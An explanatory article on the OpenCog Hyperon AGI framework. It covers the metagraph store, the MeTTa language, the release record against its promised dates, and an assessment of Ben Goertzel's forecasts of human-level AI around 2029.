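# OpenCog Hyperon and Ben Goertzel's forecast of human-level AI by about 2029

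## What is OpenCog Hyperon, and how is it meant to lead to AGI?

OpenCog Hyperon is an open-source software framework for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. It combines logical reasoning, evolutionary search, neural networks and other methods, using one shared store of knowledge. Ben Goertzel, who holds a doctorate in mathematics and has worked on AGI since the 1990s, leads the project. He told the podcast host Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that he expects human-level AI around 2029. His forecast covers the whole AI field, so it could come true without any contribution from Hyperon.

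Goertzel heads several of the organisations behind the software. DL Research's *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI* lists SingularityNET, TrueAGI, the OpenCog Foundation and the AGI Society. It also mentions that he was chief scientist of Hanson Robotics, where he worked on the humanoid robot Sophia. Goertzel founded SingularityNET, which runs a blockchain-based marketplace where developers publish AI services and earn crypto tokens when others use them. SingularityNET belongs to the Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) Alliance, a group of blockchain and AI projects. Artificial superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. According to the alliance, SingularityNET's mission is to develop AGI that is decentralised, democratic and beneficial.

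There is no agreed test for AGI. In an early book, *The Structure of Intelligence*, Goertzel defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. He later came to like a looser idea from the philosopher David Weinbaum, that an intelligent system keeps itself in existence while growing into something new, adopting and dropping goals as it does so. Goertzel concluded that a crisp definition is unnecessary. Research can proceed without one, but it is then harder to check a forecast that AGI will arrive by a given date.

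### From Webmind to Hyperon

Hyperon is the fourth in a series of systems. Goertzel's *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) lists its predecessors as Webmind (1997 to 2001), the Novamente Cognition Engine (2001 to 2008) and OpenCog (2008 to 2021). In the early 1990s, Goertzel wrote small self-organising pattern-recognition programs that led to no practical use. He wondered at the time whether they lacked scale or the approach was fundamentally flawed. Much of his later work has been an attempt to provide that scale.

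Webmind was meant to run large numbers of pattern-recognising agents across the internet with no central controller. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023), the main account of the project, attributes Webmind's failure to the infrastructure of the day. Novamente kept the philosophy but reorganised the software. Webmind had cycled through agents, each with its own functions. Novamente instead kept all its knowledge in one central structure, the Atomspace, and cycled through cognitive processes that acted on it. In 2008 the team released large parts of this code to the public as OpenCog, now called OpenCog Classic.

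OpenCog Classic was hard to scale and use. Two of its developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, connected it to the deep-learning library Torch so that symbolic and neural methods could work together. This worked, but OpenCog was far slower than modern neural-network software, especially software running on graphics processors. By about 2020, several developers also had new mathematics they wanted at the core of the system, and they decided to rebuild it almost from scratch.

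### The Atomspace

Hyperon keeps the idea of the Atomspace but implements it in new code. The Atomspace is a metagraph, which Mindplex's *ELI5* (2025) explains in steps (Mindplex is a spin-off of SingularityNET, and Goertzel corrected a draft of the article). An ordinary graph has points and links, and each link joins two points, like a friendship in a social network. In a hypergraph, one link can join any number of points, so a single link can represent a whole family. In a metagraph, a link can also join other links.

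Links to other links are useful for representing thought. "Sam is a frog" can be stored as a link between Sam and the category "frog", but "Tom doubts that Sam is a frog" needs a link from Tom to that first link, which an ordinary graph can't represent directly. In Hyperon, points and links are both "atoms", and each atom can carry further data, such as a number for its current importance.

The team considered using an existing graph database. Potapov objected that encoding a metagraph in an ordinary graph requires auxiliary points, which indexing and search must then treat specially. He also found no query engine that allowed variables in both the stored data and the query, and Hyperon's programming language depends on that.

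### MeTTa, and a worked example

The language is MeTTa, short for Meta Type Talk. Its designers want it to serve as "a language in which humans and AGIs write the behavior of AGIs", in the words of Meredith, Goertzel and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-MeTTa*, the paper that sets out its formal rules. A MeTTa program is a collection of expressions in the Atomspace, in the same form as the facts it works on. Potapov's introduction to the language starts with three facts:

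```
(Sam is a frog)
(Tom is a cat)
(Sophia is a robot)
```

When the interpreter reads these lines it simply stores them. The next line begins with an exclamation mark, which tells the interpreter to evaluate it at once:

```
! (match &self ($x is a robot) (I know $x the robot))
```

The word `match` calls the search function, and `&self` refers to the Atomspace that holds this program, which is where the search takes place. The pattern to look for comes next, followed by a template for the answer. The dollar sign marks `$x` as a variable, which can stand for anything.

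The interpreter can set `$x` to Sam when it compares the pattern with `(Sam is a frog)`, but the match fails because the pattern ends in "robot", not "frog". Tom fails for the same reason. `(Sophia is a robot)` matches because every fixed word is the same, so the interpreter sets `$x` to Sophia. It then puts that value into the template and returns `(I know Sophia the robot)`.

This resembles a database query, except that stored expressions can also contain variables. Two expressions match if some choice of values makes them identical, which logicians call unification. For example, `(A ($a $a) A)` and `($b (B B) $b)` match because setting `$b` to A and `$a` to B turns both into `(A (B B) A)`. If the second expression were `($b (B B) C)`, the match would fail because the last positions hold A and C, which are different fixed symbols. It would also fail with `($b (B $b) $b)`, because `$b` must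 be A, which makes the middle part `(B A)`, while `($a $a)` requires two identical items.

Two-sided matching lets a general rule be stored like any other data. The expression `(Implies (Human $x) (Mortal $x))` covers every human. A query for what follows from `(Human Socrates)` binds `$x` to Socrates and returns `(Mortal Socrates)`.

It also lets the same definition check a fact or find what satisfies it. In another of Potapov's examples, a frog is anything that croaks and eats flies, frogs are green, and Fritz croaks and eats flies. Evaluating `(green Fritz)` replaces "green" with "frog", then "frog" with its two conditions, and returns True. Evaluating `(green $x)` follows the same steps and finds Fritz. The program has no facts about Sam, so evaluating `(green Sam)` stops at the two unresolved conditions instead of returning False, which keeps missing knowledge distinct from falsehood.

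Since definitions are entries in the store, a program can search for them like any other fact. MeTTa also has functions for adding and removing atoms, so a program could look up its rule for "green", delete it and insert a different one. The next evaluation would use the new rule. The hope that a Hyperon system might one day improve its own code is based on this ability to change rules. Potapov notes that a Python library would not offer this ability, because Python code is not knowledge that the system can reason over.

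MeTTa's transparency is limited because a program cannot query the contents of "grounded atoms", which wrap code written in other languages, from floating-point arithmetic to entire neural networks. The language's flexibility can also break code. Adam Vandervorst, one of its developers, describes a colleague who had used the comma to mean a pair, and whose code broke when a later change to `match` gave the comma a special meaning. A program that can rewrite itself also needs a way to judge which rewrites are improvements, and in Hyperon that judgement has to come from the reasoning and learning processes that run on the Atomspace.

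### Cognitive synergy

Hyperon is a platform on which people could build many kinds of AI. The design that Goertzel's group has mainly pursued on it is CogPrime, a plan for a human-like mind that dates from 2012. Several of its processes work on the Atomspace at once:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draw uncertain conclusions from stored facts and observations.
- Evolutionary program learning, through an algorithm named MOSES, breeds small programs: it varies the candidates, keeps those that best meet a given criterion, and repeats.
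- Economic Attention Allocation (ECAN) gives atoms importance values and spreads these along the links. Atoms above a threshold make up the system's working memory.
- Neural networks handle much of perception, movement and language.

Goertzel uses the term "cognitive synergy" for what should happen when these processes share a store. A process that gets stuck can translate its unfinished work into a form another process can use. Suppose a robot has to work out which objects in a room are safe to lift. A vision network adds atoms for the objects it detects. Logical reasoning over all of them would produce far too many possible inferences, so attention values limit it to the few relevant to the goal. If no stored rule separates safe objects from unsafe ones, evolutionary learning can search for a small program that does. The reasoner can then use that program, stored as an atom, as a premise.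 Goertzel and colleagues describe many such pairings, in which, for example, newly formed concepts shorten chains of inference and simulations test speculative conclusions.

A common format lets the processes share atoms but does not ensure that sharing helps. One process could fill the store with atoms that the others have no use for. Goertzel gave the idea a mathematical form in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), but he acknowledged there that OpenCog's processes were implemented separately and that their control did not yet systematically follow the common scheme. He left a detailed account of synergy in his own architecture to future work. Six years later, the 2023 paper still described the key interactions as "suspected to be critical" for advanced AGI.

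Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks trained on huge amounts of text that power ChatGPT and Claude, have a supporting role in Hyperon. The team's working hypothesis in 2023 was that LLMs could contribute a good deal to a Hyperon-based intelligence while remaining far from its core. An LLM could interpret and produce language, serve as one of several long-term memories, or suggest actions for other processes to check. A developer can wrap an LLM so that it accepts the same kind of query as an Atomspace, using a layer that translates between formal patterns and ordinary language. MeTTa-Motto, a library that the Hyperon forum lists among the project's components, lets MeTTa scripts compose prompts and chain calls to an LLM.

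Potapov defended this division of labour in 2023 with a chess example. An LLM asked to win with a rook checkmate might call a specialised chess program, but it would have no way to pass on the rook condition, because the two systems share no representation of the board. He was describing the models of that time, which Goertzel also thought could not reach AGI alone.

### MORK and the 2025 white paper

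All of this depends on matching patterns quickly over a very large store, and the first version of MeTTa was poorly suited to that. Vandervorst pointed out that when one `match` is nested inside another, the interpreter runs a new database query for every result of the outer one. The team means to fix this with MORK, a new engine for the Atomspace that works in a computer's main memory.

MORK's lowest layer is PathMap, which the project wiki's *Overview* defines as a collection of paths with values. It is a prefix tree, in which each expression is a path from the root and expressions that begin alike share the first part of their paths. If the store held both `(Sophia is a robot)` and `(Sophia is a citizen)`, the tree would contain "Sophia is a" once and then fork. A search for everything that Sophia is goes straight to the fork and skips expressions about Sam or Tom. The tree also makes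 whole collections easier to compare. When the engine looks for what two stores have in common, it can skip an entire branch as soon as it finds no counterpart in the other tree.

The developers planned to build a "Zipper Abstract Machine" on top of the tree, modelled on a classic design for running the logic language Prolog. A zipper is a cursor that marks a position in a tree. Many cursors can work in separate branches at once, each on its own processor core, without waiting for one another. The project page, *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, lists the developers' targets: handling over a billion atoms on one high-end workstation, speed that rises almost in step with the number of cores up to 128, and potential speedups of thousands to millions of times on important tasks.

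In late 2025 Goertzel released a white paper that combines this engine with PRIMUS, a cognitive architecture that replaces CogPrime. Mindplex quotes its central aim of making goals, facts and even parts of neural networks "first-class citizens in a shared knowledge metagraph". According to Knowt's *Hyperon AGI and ASI Whitepaper Study Notes*, the paper describes two ways to include neural networks. Existing models can stay outside Hyperon, wrapped so that it can read their internal activations as well as their outputs. Alternatively, a component called QuantiMORK can store a network's arrays of numbers in the PathMap itself and train them there by predictive coding, in which each part of a network adjusts to its own local prediction errors. The second approach would remove the opaque wrapper that limited the 2023 design, at least for networks built this way.

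PRIMUS runs two loops over the Atomspace. One pursues goals, while the other refines knowledge and looks for patterns in the background. CogPrime already had this split. PRIMUS adds a common set of mathematical measures for steering every process, so that the system can compare a step of logic with a step of evolutionary search. MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025) reports that one of these, "geodesic effort", measures how difficult a line of reasoning is. Another, "weakness", favours simpler representations. New modules manage motives, admit subgoals only with a supporting certificate, and carry learning from one task to the next. To move from AGI to ASI, the white paper proposes a pipeline in which the system tries out changes to itself under safeguards. Its goals would be arranged in a hierarchy so that the important values survive each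 revision.

### Why the team expects it to scale

During the pandemic, Goertzel convinced himself that nearly all the algorithms his approach needs are approximately versions of two operations on metagraphs, folding and unfolding. Folding works through a structure piece by piece and condenses it into a result, as adding up a list does. Unfolding grows a structure from a starting point. If that is right, making these two operations fast would speed up reasoning, evolutionary learning and attention allocation together.

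The historical reason is the success of LLMs. Neural networks were an old idea that became far more capable when engineers gave them enough data and computing power. Goertzel and colleagues think other neglected methods could improve in the same way with infrastructure of similar quality.

The case for Hyperon is based on reasoning about what its parts ought to achieve together, not on measured results. The builders of the largest LLMs, by contrast, could plot how performance had improved with size in smaller models and extend the curve. Potapov says that if combining many methods proves more efficient than relying on one, Hyperon has a chance of becoming a leading AGI platform.

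Potapov also names two obstacles. First, Hyperon's metagraphs would have to grow to hold at least as much information as LLMs absorb in training. The distributed Atomspace of 2023 was a proof of concept with 300 million atoms. Second, the system would have to avoid the brittleness of older symbolic AI, whose hand-written rules tended to fail in unforeseen situations. MORK, a faster matching engine, is an attempt to overcome the first obstacle. It does not settle the second, which depends on whether Hyperon can learn its own representations of the world from experience.

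## What was promised for 2024 and 2025, and what has been released?

Goertzel's team set dates for parts of this plan, and much of the software has since been released, some of it about a year late. Nobody has published measurements showing the promised gain in speed, or announced a "baby AGI", Goertzel's informal name for an early system that people could develop into a full AGI.

| Due | Promise, and when the team made it | Outcome |
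|---|---|---|
| End of March 2024 | An alpha release (October 2023) | Came out in April 2024 |
| Autumn 2024 | A large speed-up (September 2024), which Goertzel had put at a million times (February 2024) | A faster engine in November 2025, with no published measurement near a million |
| Early 2025 | Perhaps a "baby AGI" (February 2024) | No announcement of one |
| April to June 2025 | The PLN reasoner and other cognitive components (undated roadmap) | A working PLN reasoner in August 2025 |
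| 2025 | The start of work towards AGI itself (September 2024) | Early versions of PLN from May, and the PRIMUS white paper late in the year |

### The April 2024 alpha

In October 2023, Goertzel and colleagues planned to release an alpha of Hyperon, an early, incomplete version for developers, at about the end of March 2024. Its main parts would be the MeTTa interpreter, which runs programs written in Hyperon's language, and the Distributed Atomspace, which stores knowledge across several machines.

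They were also considering some demonstrations to go with it. One was an assistant that plays Minecraft by writing small programs. Another would give a rewritable memory to the LLMs behind the humanoid robots Grace, Sophia and Desdemona. They also thought of steering image generators with symbolic rules and using PLN, Hyperon's method for uncertain reasoning, to estimate people's biological age. Over the next year or two, they hoped to build chat systems that reason better over many steps and to control crowds of characters in a video game world.

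Goertzel was bolder in February 2024, when he expected the alpha in April, spoke of a "million times speed up", and thought a "baby AGI" might follow by early 2025. He also used the term "fetal AGI", which suggests something less finished.

The alpha came out in April, a few weeks after the date in the 2023 plan, but it was not the fast system. That September Goertzel described it as very slow and told developers to expect changes to the language that would stop existing programs from working. He now expected the speed-up that autumn and the start of work towards AGI itself in 2025.

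The Minecraft idea got at least as far as test code. TrueAGI, the company that publishes the original interpreter, says in the release notes that version 0.2.4 moved some "legacy minecraft tests" out of the main code into a separate collection of examples.

Goertzel also described this slow alpha software as "self-aware", but his team uses such words in a technical sense. The 2023 paper distinguishes several meanings of "consciousness", including the awareness of self and world that people have when awake, the reflective self-understanding that adults have more of than babies, and raw subjective feeling. For practical work, it sets aside the question of feeling and looks for structures that correspond to conscious states. According to the paper, the structure in Hyperon that corresponds to waking self-awareness is the working memory.

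In that sense, "self-aware" means that the software can hold information about itself in working memory and inspect its own rules. This would not mean that the system understands itself as well as a person does, or that it feels anything. Even a simple program can keep a record of its own state, so self-awareness of this kind is weak evidence of intelligence.

### A second alpha, 19 months later

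On 13 November 2025, at the Web Summit conference in Lisbon, the ASI Alliance announced the linked releases of Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1 and the ASI:Chain DevNet. The DevNet is an early developers' network for a blockchain on which large numbers of AI agents are meant to interact. Hyperon would do the reasoning, and the chain would connect separate systems. MeTTa would also serve as a language for the chain's smart contracts, which are programs that carry out agreements automatically.

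The ASI Alliance's *What exactly is the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1?*, an answer on its community forum, describes Alpha 1 as "the first public release of our AGI framework". That is puzzling because there had already been an alpha in April 2024, and the interpreter's code had been on GitHub for years. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the repository to September 2021.

The 2024 alpha was planned to have one interpreter and one distributed store. Alpha 1 includes several of each, according to a reply to a forum user who asked about its scope (Sandra, 2025). The stores include the Distributed Atomspace and MORK, a newer engine built for speed. The interpreters include the original, a newer one called PeTTa, and MeTTaLog. The most likely explanation for the name "Alpha 1" is that the team restarted its numbering once it had fast replacements for the slow core and could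 present the whole collection as a framework.

Goertzel said in the announcement that "we now have extremely fast and scalable versions" of the Atomspace and MeTTa. The ASI Alliance gave no figures there. It said that "Sparse, pattern-heavy tasks are fast today", while later modules would extend that performance to denser work. A sparse task, such as a search for everything known about Sophia, uses only a few of the items in a large store. Training a neural network is usually dense because each step combines many numbers. The white paper's plan to train neural networks inside the Atomspace therefore depends on fast dense processing, which was still to come.

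In an interview with DL Research, Goertzel said that Alpha 1 turns AGI architecture into "something you can actually deploy". He cited MORK for speed, the Distributed Atomspace for spreading the same knowledge over clusters of machines, and MeTTa-IL, a common intermediate language that lets MeTTa code run on several engines. Developers could download and run parts of this. But Sandra had also asked whether the framework would run on the DevNet, and eight days after the joint launch the provisional answer was "not yet".

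### No sign of a beta

Hyperon does not appear to have had a beta release or a date for one. The ASI Alliance's *ASI:Cloud Exits Beta And Starts Delivering Enterprise-Grade AI Workloads* (2025) is about a different product, a service that developers use to rent graphics processors and run AI models.

SingularityNET's public roadmap has two Hyperon entries between October 2024 and the end of 2025. SingularityNET planned to use MeTTa in the robot Desdemona and in the robots of Mind Children, a related company, by the end of 2024, and to release components of the PRIMUS architecture, including PLN, by mid-2025. Neither entry is a beta, but the roadmap lists betas for Mindplex's mobile apps and for a music service called Jam Galaxy, so the organisation does announce betas when it plans them.

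The Alpha 1 announcement does not list a beta among its next steps either. The alliance promised "rapid iterations of Hyperon based on developer feedback", with more libraries and integrations. Outsiders therefore have no dated milestone after Alpha 1 against which to check the progress of the whole framework. A project can still go from alpha to useful software without calling any release a "beta", as one part of Hyperon, PeTTa, did in 2026.

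### The releases of 2026

Version 0.2.10 of the original interpreter, now the reference version of MeTTa, came out in February 2026. Most of its changes are to documentation, including a written specification of the language as this interpreter implements it. Other teams need that specification to make their own interpreters behave the same way. Earlier updates did more to connect the parts of Hyperon. Version 0.2.6 added what its developers called a "very initial low-level mork adapter", and version 0.2.9 moved to version 1.0.0 of the Distributed Atomspace.

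In late October 2026, OpenCog's official package page still described Hyperon as being at "an active pre-alpha stage of development and experimentation". This text is probably outdated, since two alphas had come out by then, but it fits the interpreter's stated purpose. The Hyperon forum describes the interpreter as a program for experimenting with the language and prototyping cognitive components, not as the engine for a large system.

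PeTTa is closer to such an engine. Its designer, Patrick Hammer, began it in 2025 and developed it with Peter Isaev and a team at SingularityNET. The reference interpreter stores a program as a tree of expressions and walks through that tree to run it. PeTTa instead translates the program into Prolog, whose implementers have spent decades making search fast.

PeTTa's translation does some of the program's work before it runs. In MeTTa, an expression in brackets can be an instruction or data. For example, `(green Fritz)` is an instruction if the program defines "green" as a function, and data otherwise. PeTTa first records each function's name and number of inputs. On a second pass, it identifies the instructions where it can and turns them into direct Prolog calls. If a function takes another function as its input, PeTTa can also write a special version for that pair.

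PeTTa 1.0 followed in March 2026. TrueAGI's *PeTTa v1.0* calls it a move from experimental to "production-ready" MeTTa execution. PeTTa can exchange data with MORK, call LLMs and neural networks from inside a MeTTa rule, and search for items by similarity as well as by exact pattern.

The reasoner moved to this new base at about the same time. TrueAGI's *PLN v0.6*, from February 2026, states that the update added no new kinds of reasoning and focused mainly on integration and stability. Version 0.5, from the previous August, was the larger change, and its developers described it as a working and efficient reasoner. It keeps possible next steps in a priority queue so that it can use limited computing on the most promising ones.

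Version 0.5 came with four examples:

- One reasons from conflicting evidence in a taxonomy.
- Another works out the cancer risk of smokers by several chains of inference.
- In a third, a robot decides which object to pick up and bring.
- The last judges how likely a plan involving household objects is to succeed.

These small demonstrations show that the rules run and can be combined. They don't test the hard part for Hyperon, which is getting useful conclusions out of a very large store that nobody has tidied in advance.

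### How much faster is it?

In *MeTTa language transpiler*, Hammer reported that PeTTa was on average at least about 500 times faster than the reference interpreter. He said his team had analyzed its performance in detail and would soon link to benchmarks that others could repeat. He also noted that the reference interpreter "lacks most optimizations", so part of the gain reflects a slow baseline.

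Hammer's figure of 500 is an average for running MeTTa code, measured against one particular interpreter. The larger figures, thousands to millions, are a target for MORK. *MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel*, the engine's introductory page, describes them as a potential gain on important tasks, not as a result. A best case on selected tasks can be much higher than an average over many, so dividing 500 by a million does not show how close Hyperon is to the target.

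Speeding up one part of a program also has a limited effect on the whole. If a program spends 99% of its time on search and search becomes a million times faster, the other 1% still takes as long as before, so the whole program runs only about 100 times faster. The overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of the original running time spent on the improved part and s is the speed-up of that part. For the whole program to run a million times faster, practically everything in it would have to improve.

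A small test can also understate a speedup. A good index saves more work as the store grows, because a search can skip more of it, so MORK might show modest gains on a small test and enormous ones on a billion atoms. PeTTa and MORK also work together, and their gains would combine where they remove different delays. Measuring these gains would require running the same task on the old and new engines and stating the store's size and the hardware. The MORK page reports no such result. It compares the hoped-for difference to that between a crocodile's brain and a human's, which can't be checked.

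### OmegaClaw

The most visible application built on this software in 2026 is OmegaClaw, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user instead of only answering questions). It is modelled on OpenClaw, a personal agent that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. According to *Agents Unleashed*, OpenClaw manages calendars, summarises emails and sends reminders. In *DeAI After Mythos*, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw as something like OpenClaw "with better security, reasoning and memory", because it is written in MeTTa and includes components of Hyperon. OmegaClaw was previously called MeTTaClaw and HyperClaw.

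Users talk to OmegaClaw through Telegram or IRC, an older chat system. OmegaClaw uses an LLM from an outside provider for part of its work. *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a guide from alliance member Fetch.ai, tells users to get a key for the LLM service ASI:One before they start, and to download a version packaged for a hackathon. It also shows how to connect OmegaClaw to other agents on Fetch.ai's network. SingularityNET's *OmegaClaw Core* describes the agent as "experimental, open-source software" that comes without a warranty.

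OmegaClaw plausibly descends from the chat systems planned in 2023, which were meant to combine an LLM with Hyperon's memory and reasoning. It is unclear how much Hyperon adds, since the agent's good results may be due to the LLM. A fair test would give the same LLM the same tasks with and without the Hyperon components. No such comparison seems to have been published, so the better reasoning Goertzel claims is still a design goal.

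### Users and test results

The 2023 plan was to follow the alpha with a campaign to attract outside developers. Goertzel admitted that earlier efforts had "pretty much failed at the 'large community'". He blamed software that was hard to use, a lack of attractive demonstrations for newcomers, and the unpopularity of AGI at the time. He thought Hyperon had a much better chance.

Outside interest appears modest. In February 2025, ten months after the first alpha, the reference interpreter had 163 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 59 forks (copies) on GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms. The Hyperon forum had only a handful of topics in March 2026. Both measures are crude, since developers may talk elsewhere and a company can use open-source code without telling anyone.

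The clearest case of practical use is at Life-like AI, where Hammer and Isaev run PeTTa for real-time reasoning and mobile robots. This work is outside SingularityNET, but the users are people who built the tool. Rejuve Biotech, which Goertzel and colleagues named as an early user for genetic data, belongs to the SingularityNET group of projects. Stronger evidence would be a report of results from a team that had no connection to the developers and chose Hyperon over other software, but no such report has come to light.

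Hyperon also does not appear to have a score on any public AI benchmark. A complete system such as OmegaClaw could take the same tests as other agents. The developers could reply that a framework should not be tested as if it were a finished AI, which is fair for MeTTa or MORK alone but less persuasive for OmegaClaw.

### Did a "baby AGI" arrive?

Goertzel's February 2024 statement expressed a hope rather than a firm commitment, and he gave no test for recognising a "baby AGI". The term suggests a human baby as the standard, which the team had already applied in the 2023 paper. There, Goertzel and colleagues acknowledged that "current pre-alpha Hyperon systems lack many aspects of general intelligence" found in ordinary one-year-old children. To meet the early 2025 date, the project would have had to close much of that gap in little more than a year.

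In September 2024, Goertzel said that work towards AGI would start in 2025, which left almost no time to develop a baby AGI by the beginning of that year. The reasoner's development fits this later timetable. Its version 0.1, released in May 2025, had only an initial set of inference rules.

For the baby AGI forecast to be testable, the term has to mean a system that learns and acts in a variety of situations in a way that observers could compare with a young child. Nobody has demonstrated a Hyperon system of that kind, so the milestone was missed. One might argue that Hyperon already qualified in 2024 in the looser sense of a system that people could develop into a full AGI, and the phrase "fetal AGI" suggests that sense. But the forecast could then hardly have failed, because an early version of any AGI project would count as long as its makers believed in it.

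When Alpha 1 came out in November 2025, Goertzel described it as a place for developers and researchers to experiment and "to build towards AGI and ASI". He did not present it as a baby AGI, and he said the framework still needed work.

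## What has Goertzel forecast, and on what grounds?

Goertzel's hope for a "baby AGI" in early 2025 applied only to Hyperon. He bases his wider forecast, of human-level AI by about 2029, on Ray Kurzweil's projections of computing power, the progress of LLMs, and his own work on Hyperon. The forecast depends mostly on Kurzweil's projections, which are a better guide to hardware than to software.

### The dates he has given

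On 1 March 2024 Goertzel gave the closing remarks at the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City. According to Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, he said the first human-level AGI would most likely arrive in 2029 or 2030, and possibly in 2027. He also gave a range of three to eight years, or 2027 to 2032. He added that he "could be wrong", and that AGI might need a quantum computer with a million qubits.

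Two headlines used 2027, the early end of Goertzel's range. Al-Sibai's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* correctly reported his estimate of 2029 or 2030, but only below the title. The National Pulse's *Artificial Superintelligence Expected by 2027* presented a possibility as an expectation. Felton (2024), in *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029*, used the likelier year. All three titles replaced human-level AI with superintelligence, which Goertzel expected to come later.

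Goertzel's own forecasts have changed since then, mostly towards earlier dates. In late 2024 he said "three to five years" in an interview for TechRadar's *‘Well the end of aging and death wouldn’t be bad’*. In 2025, after the release of GPT-5, he adopted Kurzweil's 2029 date, "plus or minus 2 or 3 years", in Info-Tech Research Group's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*. In January 2026 his best guess was 2027 or 2028, and he called 2026 "possible, not probable" in Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*.

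Goertzel gave his shortest dated estimate in spring 2026, when he wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* that human-level AGI could emerge in 12 to 18 months, though it "could easily be 36-48 months instead". The first range points to 2027 and the second to 2029 or 2030. At about the same time, in a debate with Shapira that Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!* dates to 19 May 2026, he kept his forecast of 2029 but said AGI might come in 2027 or slip to 2032.

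Those outer years are the ones he gave in Panama. The shorter figures therefore look like changes of emphasis within one range for different audiences. He does not appear to have published a new date since.

### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, set out his argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). As Goertzel described it to Shapira, Kurzweil and his colleagues collected data on the capability of computers, fitted curves and extended them. They projected that by about 2029, a desktop computer or a server in a rack would have roughly the capability of a human brain. Kurzweil expected that software would then catch up.

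Because computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in the hardware estimate shifts the predicted date by relatively few years. If computing power doubles every T years and matching the brain takes k times as much of it as Kurzweil assumed, computers will match the brain T × log₂(k) years later than he predicted. A tenfold error delays the date by about 3.3 years if power doubles annually, and 6.6 years if it doubles every two years. A thousandfold error delays it by about 10 or 20 years. Nobody has measured how much computing a brain does, so a margin of two or three years is tight. Goertzel notes that Kurzweil expected good speech recognition about five years before it worked well.

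The step from hardware to software is much weaker. Kurzweil's crossing point is for a single machine, but a large company can link thousands of them. A thousand machines provide about as much computing power as one machine after ten doublings, so on the same curve such a company would have matched the brain's computing power 10 to 20 years before 2029, and AGI should already exist if hardware were all that was missing.

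As a teenager, Goertzel tried to write AI programs for an Atari 400 with 16 kilobytes of memory. Programs that seemed like they should work didn't, and he concluded that people do not understand thinking well enough to imitate it. He still rejects the idea that scale is enough: "You can't implement dumb things at large scale and get smart systems." One of his examples is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. He expects fixing this to require a better learning algorithm, not just a bigger computer.

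In an early 2007 talk, Goertzel (2007) argued that neuroscientists did not understand higher cognition at all and that copying the brain to get the software would take until around 2040. He introduced this passage as a "potshot" at Kurzweil's predictions.

Goertzel argues that better hardware leads to better software through experiment. Cheaper computing lets more people try more ideas, some of the ideas work, and the successes attract money for further experiments. This is plausible, and LLMs are a good example, but it doesn't establish a year. That also depends on how many ideas are still missing, and Goertzel thinks roughly none are. He said in the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans* (2018) that researchers probably already had the core algorithms and needed to connect them differently. If he is right, the remaining work is engineering,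 which might well keep pace with hardware. Anyone who thinks a basic discovery is still missing has little reason to accept 2029, even if the hardware curve is accurate.

### What the progress of LLMs adds

Goertzel thinks LLMs cannot reach AGI alone because they are poor at grounding their reasoning in observation, at several kinds of memory, and at creativity. Developers also freeze an LLM's weights after training, whereas a brain keeps learning.

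LLMs support his forecast indirectly, by drawing money into the field and speeding up research. In the 2025 interview he said he had made about ten small programs before breakfast that day to test an algorithm, and that AI tools had made his prototyping 20 to 50 times faster. Prototyping is only part of research, so research as a whole speeds up by less.

By spring 2026 he was also arguing that LLM scaling had flattened, with ten times the training compute giving roughly a twofold improvement on benchmarks. This is in tension with his use of LLM progress as a sign that AGI is near. The two views are compatible if disappointment with scaling sends money and talent to other methods, as he says it does. But in that case the LLM record is evidence only of how many people are pursuing AGI, not of how close it is.

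Later results don't fit the flattening claim well either. Goertzel wrote that the improvements were not the kinds of generalisation that AGI researchers care about. The ARC-AGI-3 test puts an agent into unfamiliar environments and leaves it to work out the goals. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. The second score partly supports Goertzel's long-held view that the memory built around a model matters.

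Success on tidy tests may still be weak evidence of how well AI can do ordinary work. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) toured experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He considers the gap between clean and messy tasks one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

### Hyperon as evidence

When Goertzel cited Hyperon in Panama, it was still a design, and its first alpha was a month away. Two years later, the architecture meant to produce human-level intelligence was still under construction. Goertzel told Shapira that the scalable infrastructure "now basically works" and that his team was moving a couple of decades of AGI prototypes onto it.

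Goertzel also thinks a real breakthrough will probably require LLMs that update their weights as they interact with people. Partly for this purpose, his team is developing FabricPC, a framework for training neural networks by predictive coding. In the 2025 interview, he said that no one had yet got predictive coding to work at a huge scale.

The most encouraging sign Goertzel reports is OmegaClaw, the agent that combines an LLM with Hyperon's memory and reasoning. He called it the first practical system of his AGI career to show far more capability than he thought he had put in. He conceded that the gain does not necessarily show on benchmarks, and his impression is weak evidence because he is judging his own system.

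Goertzel's three grounds, which he called "converging", are not independent, so their agreement is less persuasive than it would be if they were. Faster computers made LLMs possible, and Hyperon's designers are also counting on faster computers. If the computing trend falters, or matters less than Kurzweil thought, all three grounds weaken.

### Novella's objection

The neurologist Steven Novella made a similar complaint within a week of the Panama talk. In *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024), he treated the appeals to Kurzweil's curve and to LLM progress as versions of one argument, that a technology growing exponentially now will keep doing so. He replied that technologies often stall, and gave as examples the hydrogen economy, which did not arrive, and airliners, which are no faster than they were 50 years ago.

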